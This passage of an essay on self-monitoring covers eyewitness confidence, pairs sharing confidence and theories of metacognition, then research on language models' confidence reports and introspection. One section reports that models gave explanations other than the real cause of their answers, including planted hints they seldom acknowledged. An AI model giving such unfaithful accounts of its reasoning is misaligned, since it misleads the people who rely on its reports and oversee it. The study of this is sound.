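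Recording confidence early does not help if what makes the witness confident is misleading. A witness presumably feels confident because a face matches her memory, and an innocent person who resembles the culprit may match it well. In an experiment by Colloff, Wade and Strange, the culprit had a distinctive feature such as a black eye. When the suspect was the only person in the lineup with that feature, highly confident identifications were right about 66% of the time, compared with about 86% when the lineup was fair. The witnesses' confidence may have reflected how good the match was in both cases, but a good match was weaker evidence of guilt in the unfair lineups. Some commentators still think confidence is useful when conditions are poor. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, Laura Mickes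 and two colleagues argued that knowing how confident a witness was may help a jury more than knowing whether the police followed the best procedures.

The listener also needs to know how often lineups contain the culprit. Using data from one set of fair lineups, Wixted and Wells calculate that if 35% of lineups contain the culprit, the estimated figure for Houston, a highly confident identification is about 90% likely to be right and a low-confidence one about 63%. If police put people in lineups on a hunch, both likelihoods fall, although the witnesses may be monitoring their memories just as well.

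It is less clear how witnesses should express their confidence. Arndorfer and Charman (2022), in *Assessing the Effect of Eyewitness Identification Confidence Assessment Method*, note that experts used to recommend recording the witness's own words and now recommend a scale of words or numbers. A scale makes reports easier to compare, but two witnesses may still mean different things by "80%".

### Pairs who share their confidence

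People who make decisions together have to interpret each other's confidence scales. In *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010), Bahrad Bahrami and colleagues used a contrast task like the one in the first section, in which partners chose between two displays and discussed any disagreement. When partners were similarly good at seeing the difference, they did better together than the better partner did alone, as long as they could talk freely. This was true even when nobody told them whether their decisions were correct.

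Partners could not have gained this advantage by sharing only their choices. Suppose each is right 84% of the time. If they toss a coin whenever they disagree, the pair is also right 84% of the time. To do better, they need to know who is more likely to be right on a given trial.

Bahrami and colleagues proposed that each partner communicates how strong the evidence looks relative to the usual noise in her own vision. Suppose one partner's evidence averages s₁ units of noise in favour of the correct display, and the other's averages s₂. If they go with whichever display the sum of their reports favours, the sum averages s₁ + s₂. Its noise is √2, because independent noise partly cancels. The pair's sensitivity is therefore

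s = (s₁ + s₂) / √2.

With s₁ and s₂ both equal to 1, each partner is right 84% of the time, and the pair is right 92% of the time. But if one partner's sensitivity is only 0.3, the pair is right 82% of the time, less often than the better partner alone. In the model, sharing confidence helps only if the weaker partner is at least √2 − 1, or about 41%, as sensitive as the stronger one. This would explain why conferring did harm when one partner saw much better than the other (see the first section).

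The harm arises because each partner reports evidence on their own scale. When the weaker partner reports evidence two units above the noise, it is unusually strong for her, but it may still be worse than one-unit evidence from her partner. If both partners instead reported their actual odds of being right, as given by the formula in the section on wordless signals, the odds would already account for how well each of them sees. Combining those reports would make the pair right about 85% of the time, slightly better than the stronger partner alone. To report her odds accurately, however, a person has to know how good she is at the task, as well as how this trial compares with her others.

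Words may help partners agree on a scale for confidence. In *Coming to Terms* (2012), Riccardo Fusaroli and colleagues analysed what pairs said to each other during this kind of task. Pairs who adopted each other's expressions for confidence tended to benefit more from working together. Copying each other's language in general had no such benefit. We would expect this if partners need to learn, for instance, that one person's "I saw something" means the same as the other's "pretty sure". But the evidence is correlational, and pairs might also have settled on a vocabulary because their earlier decisions had gone well.

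These experiments support the aid claim about communication, because talking let partners combine confidence that neither could observe in the other. They don't show that the confidence was in words before anyone spoke. Shea and Frith think confidence is a common currency that lets the brain weigh information from different sources, much as two partners weigh each other's reports. They also think a percept can carry a degree of confidence without the mind representing its content a second time. If so, the partners put into words a quantity that each brain already used for its own decisions.

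### Which reports each account would trust

The accounts in the earlier sections mostly concern what self-monitoring is, and few specify when a listener should believe a report. But each account's view of where reports come from implies something about when to believe them.

Bermúdez's argument applies to reports about how one's thoughts support one another, such as "my evidence doesn't show that it was Austen". If he is right, people should be better at detecting faults in that support when they put the thoughts into full sentences, and much worse when they have no sentences of any kind to use. Whether a witness can put her memory of a face into words should matter less, because her doubt about the memory could be one of the simpler analogues. His account therefore gives little guidance on the lineup and contrast experiments. It also concerns the medium in which people think about their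 thoughts, and a clear, complete sentence can still be false, as Thompson's later claim to have been certain was.

On Rolls's account, a listener should attend most to reports of where a plan went wrong. In the example of Ana's party, "I think it was my cousin" would be right 78% of the time, while picking one of the three steps at random would be right a third of the time. The best check would be whether changing that step alone made the next attempt succeed. Such a report can carry a good deal of information without privileged access, because a friend who knew the plan and the probabilities would blame the cousin too. Mental arithmetic is a fairer test of self-monitoring because only the person doing it knows which intermediate steps she took. An observer who saw only the problem and the wrong answer would often be unable to find the slip.

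On Rosenthal's theory, Ana's sincere "I'm unsure" is evidence of her actual state only if her higher-order thoughts are reliable. Even then, it helps a listener only if her uncertainty matches her chance of being wrong, and the theory doesn't predict how often it does. A bet can help show whether the mistake is in her report or in her certainty. If Ana says she is certain but refuses to bet, her higher-order thought may be wrong about her state. If she bets heavily and loses, that thought may be right and her certainty misplaced.

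Proust's account makes more definite predictions. If confidence comes from feelings that arise while someone is doing a task, people's reports should be most useful when they are made soon after an attempt and are about that attempt. They should be less useful when something other than knowledge makes an answer come easily. The lineup research fits both predictions. A witness's initial confidence is a good guide to accuracy, but later confidence is not. Wixted and Wells also note that witnesses become more confident when they prepare for cross-examination, presumably because rehearsal makes the memory more vivid and easier to retrieve. But Proust needs an additional account of how people remember or reconstruct past feelings to explain why witnesses later misremember how sure they were when they made their choice.

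Carruthers's theory explains such mistakes more directly. Wells and colleagues think that most witnesses never form a clear memory of how confident they were and, when asked, infer it from what they now know ("I picked the right man, so I must have been sure"). They cite an experiment in which participants spent three minutes thinking privately about their confidence and their view of the culprit before receiving feedback. This largely removed the effect, as we would expect if it gave them a memory to rely on. On Carruthers's theory, a listener should therefore distrust a report whenever the speaker has had misleading evidence about herself, even if she is sincere and feels no uncertainty about her own mind. But these errors, like those in some of the confabulation experiments, are about a *past* state, so Nichols and Stich can say that the witnesses detected their confidence correctly at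 the time and had to guess at it later.

An experiment on current confidence could separate the interpretive and procedural accounts more clearly. After each answer, participants would see a response time on a screen, then say how sure they were and place a bet. Some of the times would be false, making a quick answer appear slow. Carruthers thinks that statements of confidence come from interpreting cues about oneself, while bets depend mainly on expectations about the world. If he is right, the false times should change what people say more than they change the bets. If statements and bets both come from the feeling of how the attempt went, the false times should have little effect on either, unless people had reason to trust the screen more than the feeling.

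## What do language models' reports about themselves show?

Monkeys and infants may monitor themselves without being able to say so, whereas language models can describe uncertainty fluently whether or not they monitor anything. A language model is a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. People often write sentences such as "I'm not sure, but I think it was Jane Austen", so a model could learn where such sentences usually appear without having any signal that tracks its own errors.

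If some models use the words for doubt without monitoring themselves, then the ability to use those words is not enough for self-monitoring. That would leave open whether self-monitoring needs language, since all these models have learned language. They are still useful to study because researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times without its earlier answers affecting later ones, and can read or change the numbers inside many of the networks.

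### Three sources of confidence

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) distinguishes three ways to find out how confident a model is in an answer, such as its answer to who wrote *Middlemarch*. A researcher can look up the probability the model gave to its answer. She can also ask the question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer, which may vary because the model chooses its words partly at random. Or she can ask the model to state how sure it is.

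Only the third method, in which the model states its confidence, produces a report. The probability resembles the firing rates in Insabato's first network, which reflect how a decision went whether or not anything monitors them. An observer can measure agreement between repeated answers without asking the model about itself. The first two methods therefore provide a baseline. If a listener already has their results, the model's stated confidence helps him only if it improves his predictions.

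Two studies from 2022 started much of this work. Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether their own answers were true and measured the probability the models gave to "True". According to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), the models tended to be more confident in their correct answers, but not always. Lin and colleagues had a model state its confidence in words or numbers. Models have since become far more capable, and stated confidence now matters more because some companies do not let outsiders see the probabilities.

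Later studies disagree about which source is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes three of them. In one, stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated from samples. In another, token probabilities were better for less common questions, and in the third, agreement was better than stated confidence. The paper also finds that which source does best can depend on how researchers compare them, even for the same answers.

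*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on 50 difficult science questions. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with being right, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for Kadavath's measure. With only 50 questions, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.14, so their order could easily be due to chance. Stated confidence did best when the measures were compared by how many errors a listener would accept if he took the most confident answers first. On 50 problems from a mathematics competition, the model was hardly ever right, and the researchers could extract a stated confidence for only three. Those three were almost the same and averaged 92%.

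Even smaller models behave much like Ben, who said "70%" after every answer, except that they are also overconfident. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. How evenly the network spreads its probability over possible next tokens distinguishes right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does. These models therefore meet the first of the four conditions for a useful report, since a signal inside them varies with whether they are right. They largely fail the second, because that signal hardly affects what they say. The same paper cites work by Miao and Ungar in which the internal signals for accuracy and stated confidence pointed in unrelated directions, so one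 can change without the other.

Other models state their confidence inaccurately partly because they misuse the confidence scale. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured an expected calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27 for the stated confidence of four models, and 0.03 to 0.11 for their token probabilities, which the researchers had already adjusted to match the models' success rates. When they adjusted the stated confidence in a similar way, its error fell to 0.032 or less. They conclude that the signal behind the stated confidence was sound and that the models only used the scale badly.

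The adjustment alone does not show that the signal was sound, because it could also turn a model that always said "90%" into another Ben, whose reports are perfectly calibrated but carry no information. Stated confidence also helped predict which questions the models would decline to answer, even when the researchers took other measures into account, and this is better evidence that the signal was sound. Similarly, Hampton's monkeys declined the memory tests they were likely to fail.

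The strongest recent models do better, though not uniformly. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Two models beat the human tester, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a calibrated baseline that guesses at random. Even a fairly accurate model can score worse than that baseline if it is overconfident. Someone who guesses among four options and always says "25%" scores 0.19, while a model that is right 70% of the time and always says "99%" scores 0.29.

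### Training models to admit mistakes

Developers can train a model to express doubt, but this may only teach it to produce admissions. Suppose a model gains one point for admitting a real mistake and loses c points for calling a correct answer a mistake. If an answer has a probability p of being right, an admission brings an average of

(1 − p) − cp

points, so it pays to admit a mistake whenever p is below 1/(1 + c). If false admissions cost nothing, the best strategy is to admit a mistake after every answer. The model would then admit all its errors, and its admissions would carry no information. If a false admission costs three points, the model should admit a mistake only when it is at least 75% likely to be wrong. The share of errors that a model admits therefore means little unless researchers also report how often it disowns correct answers.

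A reward based on the Brier score avoids this problem. If the model states a confidence of q, its average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when q equals p. The model therefore does best by stating its actual chance of being right. By contrast, if it earns a reward only for correct answers, nothing in the reward keeps its stated confidence accurate. This may be part of the reason that, as *Position* (2026) notes, calibration can get worse when developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful responses.

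Training can also improve sensitivity. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a training method that raised the area under the type 2 curve from 0.84 to 0.88 on questions like those used in training. The researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to each digit it might state. Because this area depends only on the order of the ratings, simply lowering them all could not have produced the improvement. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the Brier score improved from 0.31 to 0.23, which is some evidence that the model had learned more than how often it was right on one set of questions.

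It is less clear whether such a model monitors each attempt. It might have learned that it often fails at certain kinds of question, as Ana might say "I'm not sure" after every question about a Victorian novel. *Position* discusses training in which the model has to estimate its chance of success *before* it answers. A well-trained model could do this from the question and its general record, without monitoring its answer at all. To test whether a model monitors each attempt, researchers could have it answer the same question many times and state its confidence after each answer. If it were more confident after right answers than after wrong ones, the difficulty of the question could not explain the difference. They would still have to check that the wrong answers were not simply ones that any reader would find implausible.

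### Explaining and predicting an answer

Models also explain their answers, and some of these explanations resemble the shoppers' explanations for choosing a pair of stockings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who gave models multiple-choice examples in which the first option was always correct. The models then tended to choose the first option on new questions, but generally gave other reasons for their choice. In later work by Chen and colleagues, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering used hints that the researchers had planted in the prompt, but acknowledged them in only a minority of cases.

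These explanations fail the second condition, because the actual cause of the answer had little effect on the model's explanation. As with the shoppers, a mistake about the cause of a choice is poor evidence about other kinds of self-knowledge, such as knowing how likely the answer is to be correct.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They trained models to answer hypothetical questions about themselves, such as what the second character of their response to a given prompt would be. A model predicted its own responses better than a second model did, even though the researchers had trained the second model on the same facts about the first. They concluded that models have privileged access to information about themselves.

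*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) suggests another explanation. The second model may be bad at predicting the first because the two learned from different text or generalise in different ways. A model more similar to the first would be a better comparison. Binder's models also needed special training before they did well.

Song and colleagues ran a stricter test on 21 openly available models. They first compared the probabilities that each model gave to two sentences that differed in grammar:

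direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

They then asked the model which sentence was better English and measured its preference between the two possible answers. If models have privileged access, a model's answers should match its own probabilities more closely than those of a very similar model, such as one that differs only in the random numbers used to start its training.

The researchers found no such advantage. On the 294 pairs of sentences on which the models disagreed, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and it was no higher than the correlation between its answers and the probabilities of closely related models. A second experiment, in which models judged which word should come next, gave the same result, even with nonsensical texts that had no correct continuation.

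This is good evidence that the models' answers did not draw specifically on their own probabilities. But the question "Which sentence is better English?" is about English. If somebody asks Ana, she thinks about the sentences without estimating how likely she would be to say them. The models may also have been answering this first-order question, and most of them answered it well. The experiment is therefore a reason not to use such answers as evidence about a model's probabilities, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model could report its own uncertainty if asked.

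### Inserting a concept into a network

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tried to control what a model should report. As a network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activations of Anthropic's Claude models when someone asked about a word such as "bread", and subtracted the average for other words. He took the difference, v, to represent the concept of bread. He then added it to the model's activations, h, during an unrelated conversation:

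new activations = h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the insertion. He told the model that he might insert a "thought" and asked whether it detected one.

Lindsey counts a model's report as introspective only if it meets four requirements. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That influence must run inside the network, not through words the model has already produced. The report must also come from a representation *of* the state, not just from a tendency to say a related word. Lindsey requires the influence to be internal because a model processes its own earlier output as it writes. If it began writing about bread, it could infer from its own words that a concept had been inserted, much as Carruthers thinks people learn about their beliefs by interpreting what they say to themselves. Lindsey therefore counted a success only if the model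 reported an insertion before it mentioned the concept.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. The released versions of the models never reported an insertion in 100 trials where nothing was inserted. Lindsey also inserted the concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was clearly "no". The models did not say "yes" more often, so the insertions had not simply made them more agreeable.

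A "yes" from such a model is much more useful than a "no". Suppose half the trials contain an insertion, and the model says "yes" on 20% of those trials and never on the others. Every "yes" is certain to be right, but a "no" lowers the chance of an insertion only from 50% to 44%, and the reports provide an average of only 0.11 bits of information per trial. Treating a "yes" as certain is also slightly optimistic, because a model with a 3% false alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 100 trials. With that false alarm rate, a "yes" would be right 87% of the time.

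In another experiment, Lindsey put an irrelevant word into the model's earlier response and asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If he had also inserted the word's concept into the model's activations before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. The experiment resembles Johansson and Hall's swapped photographs, except that Lindsey could also alter the activations that would have revealed the swap. It suggests that the model's report about its past intention depended partly on its earlier activations, and that changing those activations could make the report false.

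However, a model could detect every inserted concept and still be unable to tell when it had made an error, such as naming the wrong novelist. Models also never encounter inserted concepts in ordinary use, as Lindsey acknowledges.

### Detecting that something is odd

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. With garbled responses excluded, Qwen reported an insertion on up to 54% of trials, depending on the layer, and Llama on up to 32%. Neither model reported one in a total of 80 trials without an insertion. But Qwen named the right concept on at most 14% of trials, and Llama on at most 13%.

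When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Both models' wrong guesses tended to be common words for concrete, pleasant things, and were unrelated to the inserted concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then guess. In a further test, they made the model produce the concept word just before the question. This improved naming of the concept more than detection of the insertion, as we would expect if naming and detection depend on different processes.

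Such an alarm is useful, but like the total firing rate in Insabato's second network, it doesn't show what went wrong.

Part of the effect also seems to be a bias towards "yes". At one layer where Qwen often detected insertions, a strong insertion also made it answer "yes" on 29% of trials when asked if it felt as if it had hands, and on 16% when asked if Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered "yes" to the main question more often. But at many other layers, the models said that *another* model had received a thought as often as they said that they had.

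In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Uzay Macar and colleagues studied how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, detects an inserted concept. They found a group of features, or patterns of activity, that make the model answer "no" by default. Other features, in the layers just after the insertion, respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress this default. Naming the concept depends mostly on different mechanisms in later layers.

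The models gained the ability to detect insertions in training that followed the initial stage of text prediction. Before that training, Gemma reported an insertion on about 40% of trials, whether or not there had been one. In another model, whose developers have published versions from each stage, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse responses. Training that model to imitate good responses had not produced it. Learning to predict human text gave the models the words for such reports, but in these two cases it did not make the reports accurate.

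Later training can also suppress accurate reports. Developers often train models to deny having thoughts or feelings. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activity associated with refusals, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. If half the trials contained an insertion, this would increase the information in its reports from about 0.06 to 0.28 bits per trial. The original model failed the fourth condition because something other than the signal had a stronger effect on its words. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes similar results in other open models, which usually denied an insertion even when the probabilities they gave to possible answers showed that they had detected it.

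Other researchers doubt that such detection is self-monitoring. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model must not be able to pass a test of introspection by using the text it receives, and that its report must depend on a representation of its own internal states. Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very accurate without representing the activations as a state of the model.

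Singh and colleagues first re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. In one, the labels came from the model's response to short descriptions of right and wrong behaviour. The team found that simple classifiers given only the input text did as well as the models. When the team removed the connection between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models did little better than they would have by always choosing the most common label. The original experiments therefore did not show privileged access, because an observer with the same text could have made the predictions.

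Inserted concepts avoid this problem because they don't appear in the text. But in Lindsey's experiment every trial with an insertion was also unusual, so a model could succeed just by detecting that its state was unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its activations unchanged. Two of the open models that had detected insertions, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, often reported an inserted thought on these trials too. When the researchers asked them whether the prompt, the activations or neither had been changed, the models could not reliably tell the two changes apart.

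This shows that the models' "yes" did not specifically mean that somebody had changed their activations. They may still have been monitoring their own states. A person with a strange, intrusive thought may be right that something is wrong without knowing whether the cause is a drug or something she read. Singh and colleagues accept that monitoring a state is different from identifying its source. They could not test Lindsey's models, which are not available outside Anthropic in the form he used. Their argument from the threshold rule is stronger, because it applies even to a model that succeeds. Carruthers makes essentially the same argument about animals.

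### Words that the model has not produced

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied which internal states a model can report, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which appeared in July 2026. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the network's final activations, for the current token and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand passages:

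J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer).

Multiplying a layer's activations by J and converting the result into words gives a list of words that those activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later. Averaging over many passages finds patterns that make a word easier to produce in general, not just in one context. The J-space is the collection of these patterns.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Claude silently chose a sport and then named it. Just before it answered, the most prominent word in the J-space was "soccer". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", Claude reported that it had been thinking of rugby. In another experiment, Claude had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant"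 changed its answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

These experiments are good evidence for the second condition, because changing the state changed the report. But the report "rugby" could come directly from the state, without the model representing that it was thinking of rugby. Lindsey's fourth requirement excludes this kind of case. The spider result concerns reasoning about animals, a first-order task.

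Other examples come closer to self-monitoring. When the researchers told Claude not to think about something, the forbidden concept still appeared in the J-space, often together with "damn" and "failure". These words might reflect a judgement that the attempt had failed, or they might appear because people often write such things when they fail to suppress a thought. To tell which, researchers could check whether "failure" becomes more prominent as the forbidden concept grows stronger, with the instruction and text unchanged. The word "ERROR" also appeared in the J-space when Claude read code that contained a bug, but that fault was in the code rather than in Claude's reasoning.

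The J-space is also relevant to what form a model's thoughts take. It accounts for less than a tenth of the network's activity. Without it, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but almost completely lost the ability to reason in several steps. This fits Clark's and Jackendoff's view that words help with reasoning even if most thinking happens without them. It gives less support to Bermúdez's view, which requires sentences, because the standard version of the method finds only patterns linked to single tokens. A list such as "Austen, wrong, novel" does not show who believes what. Gurnee and colleagues also searched specifically for patterns linked to words, in a network trained mainly on text, so it is unsurprising that they found words to be important.

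Another result relates to Carruthers's claim that people use one faculty to understand themselves and others. When the researchers removed the J-space, Claude's descriptions of both its own experience and someone else's became flatter and more mechanical. This would happen if the J-space supported a shared faculty for interpreting minds, but also if it supported a general ability to write vividly.

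The term "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of the brain on which information becomes conscious, meaning available for report and reasoning, when many systems can use it. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, likewise says that their work does not show whether Claude has them.

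### What should count as introspection?

Some of the disagreement about these results is about what "introspection" means. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states or mechanisms and that state or mechanism helped cause the description. Their example involves temperature, a setting that determines how randomly a model chooses its next word. A model wrote a short sentence about elephants and then correctly inferred from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low.

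Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this definition is too broad. If an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up, he can correctly say whether he has a fever, but he has not introspected. They propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

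They then tested four models from OpenAI and Google. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when prompted for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when prompted for a factual sentence, whatever the actual temperature was. Overall, the models judged temperature no better than chance, and no better for their own sentences than for those of other models.

The experiment shows that these models based their answers on the style of the sentence. But temperature is a poor test of privileged access, because the software applies it after the network has calculated its probabilities. The network has no internal record of the setting, just as a person has no inner sense of her blood type. A better test would use something the network represents, such as a concept that a researcher has inserted.

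The definitions give different verdicts on the two main examples:

| Definition | Inferring the temperature from a sentence | Detecting an inserted concept |
|---|---|---|
| Comsa and Shanahan: the state causes an accurate description | Introspection, when correct | Introspection |
| Song and colleagues: more reliable than an equally cheap outside method | Not introspection | Depends on what an outsider can inspect |
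| Lindsey: accurate, caused by the state, internal, and based on a representation of it | Not introspection | Probably introspection, but the last requirement has only indirect support |
| Singh and colleagues: privileged access and a representation of the model's own states | Not introspection | Not established |

If Carruthers is right that people interpret themselves, much as the models interpreted their sentences, ordinary human self-knowledge would count as introspection under Comsa and Shanahan's definition. It might also count under Song and colleagues' definition, because other people lack some of the evidence a person has about themselves. It would not count under Singh and colleagues' strong notion, which requires a separate capacity to inspect one's own states. Singh and colleagues recognise this and say they are criticising only claims that models have such a capacity.

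Song and colleagues take computation into account because their aim is practical, and nobody needs a model's report if a check that takes less computation works as well. But this makes introspection depend on which methods other people have. A program that measured the size of a model's activations might detect many inserted concepts with very little computation. If outsiders gained the access needed to run it, the model would no longer count as introspecting, although nothing in the model had changed. This result is sensible for someone deciding whether to rely on a model's report, but it is irrelevant to whether the model represents its own states, because a representation does not disappear when an observer finds another way to detect what it represents.
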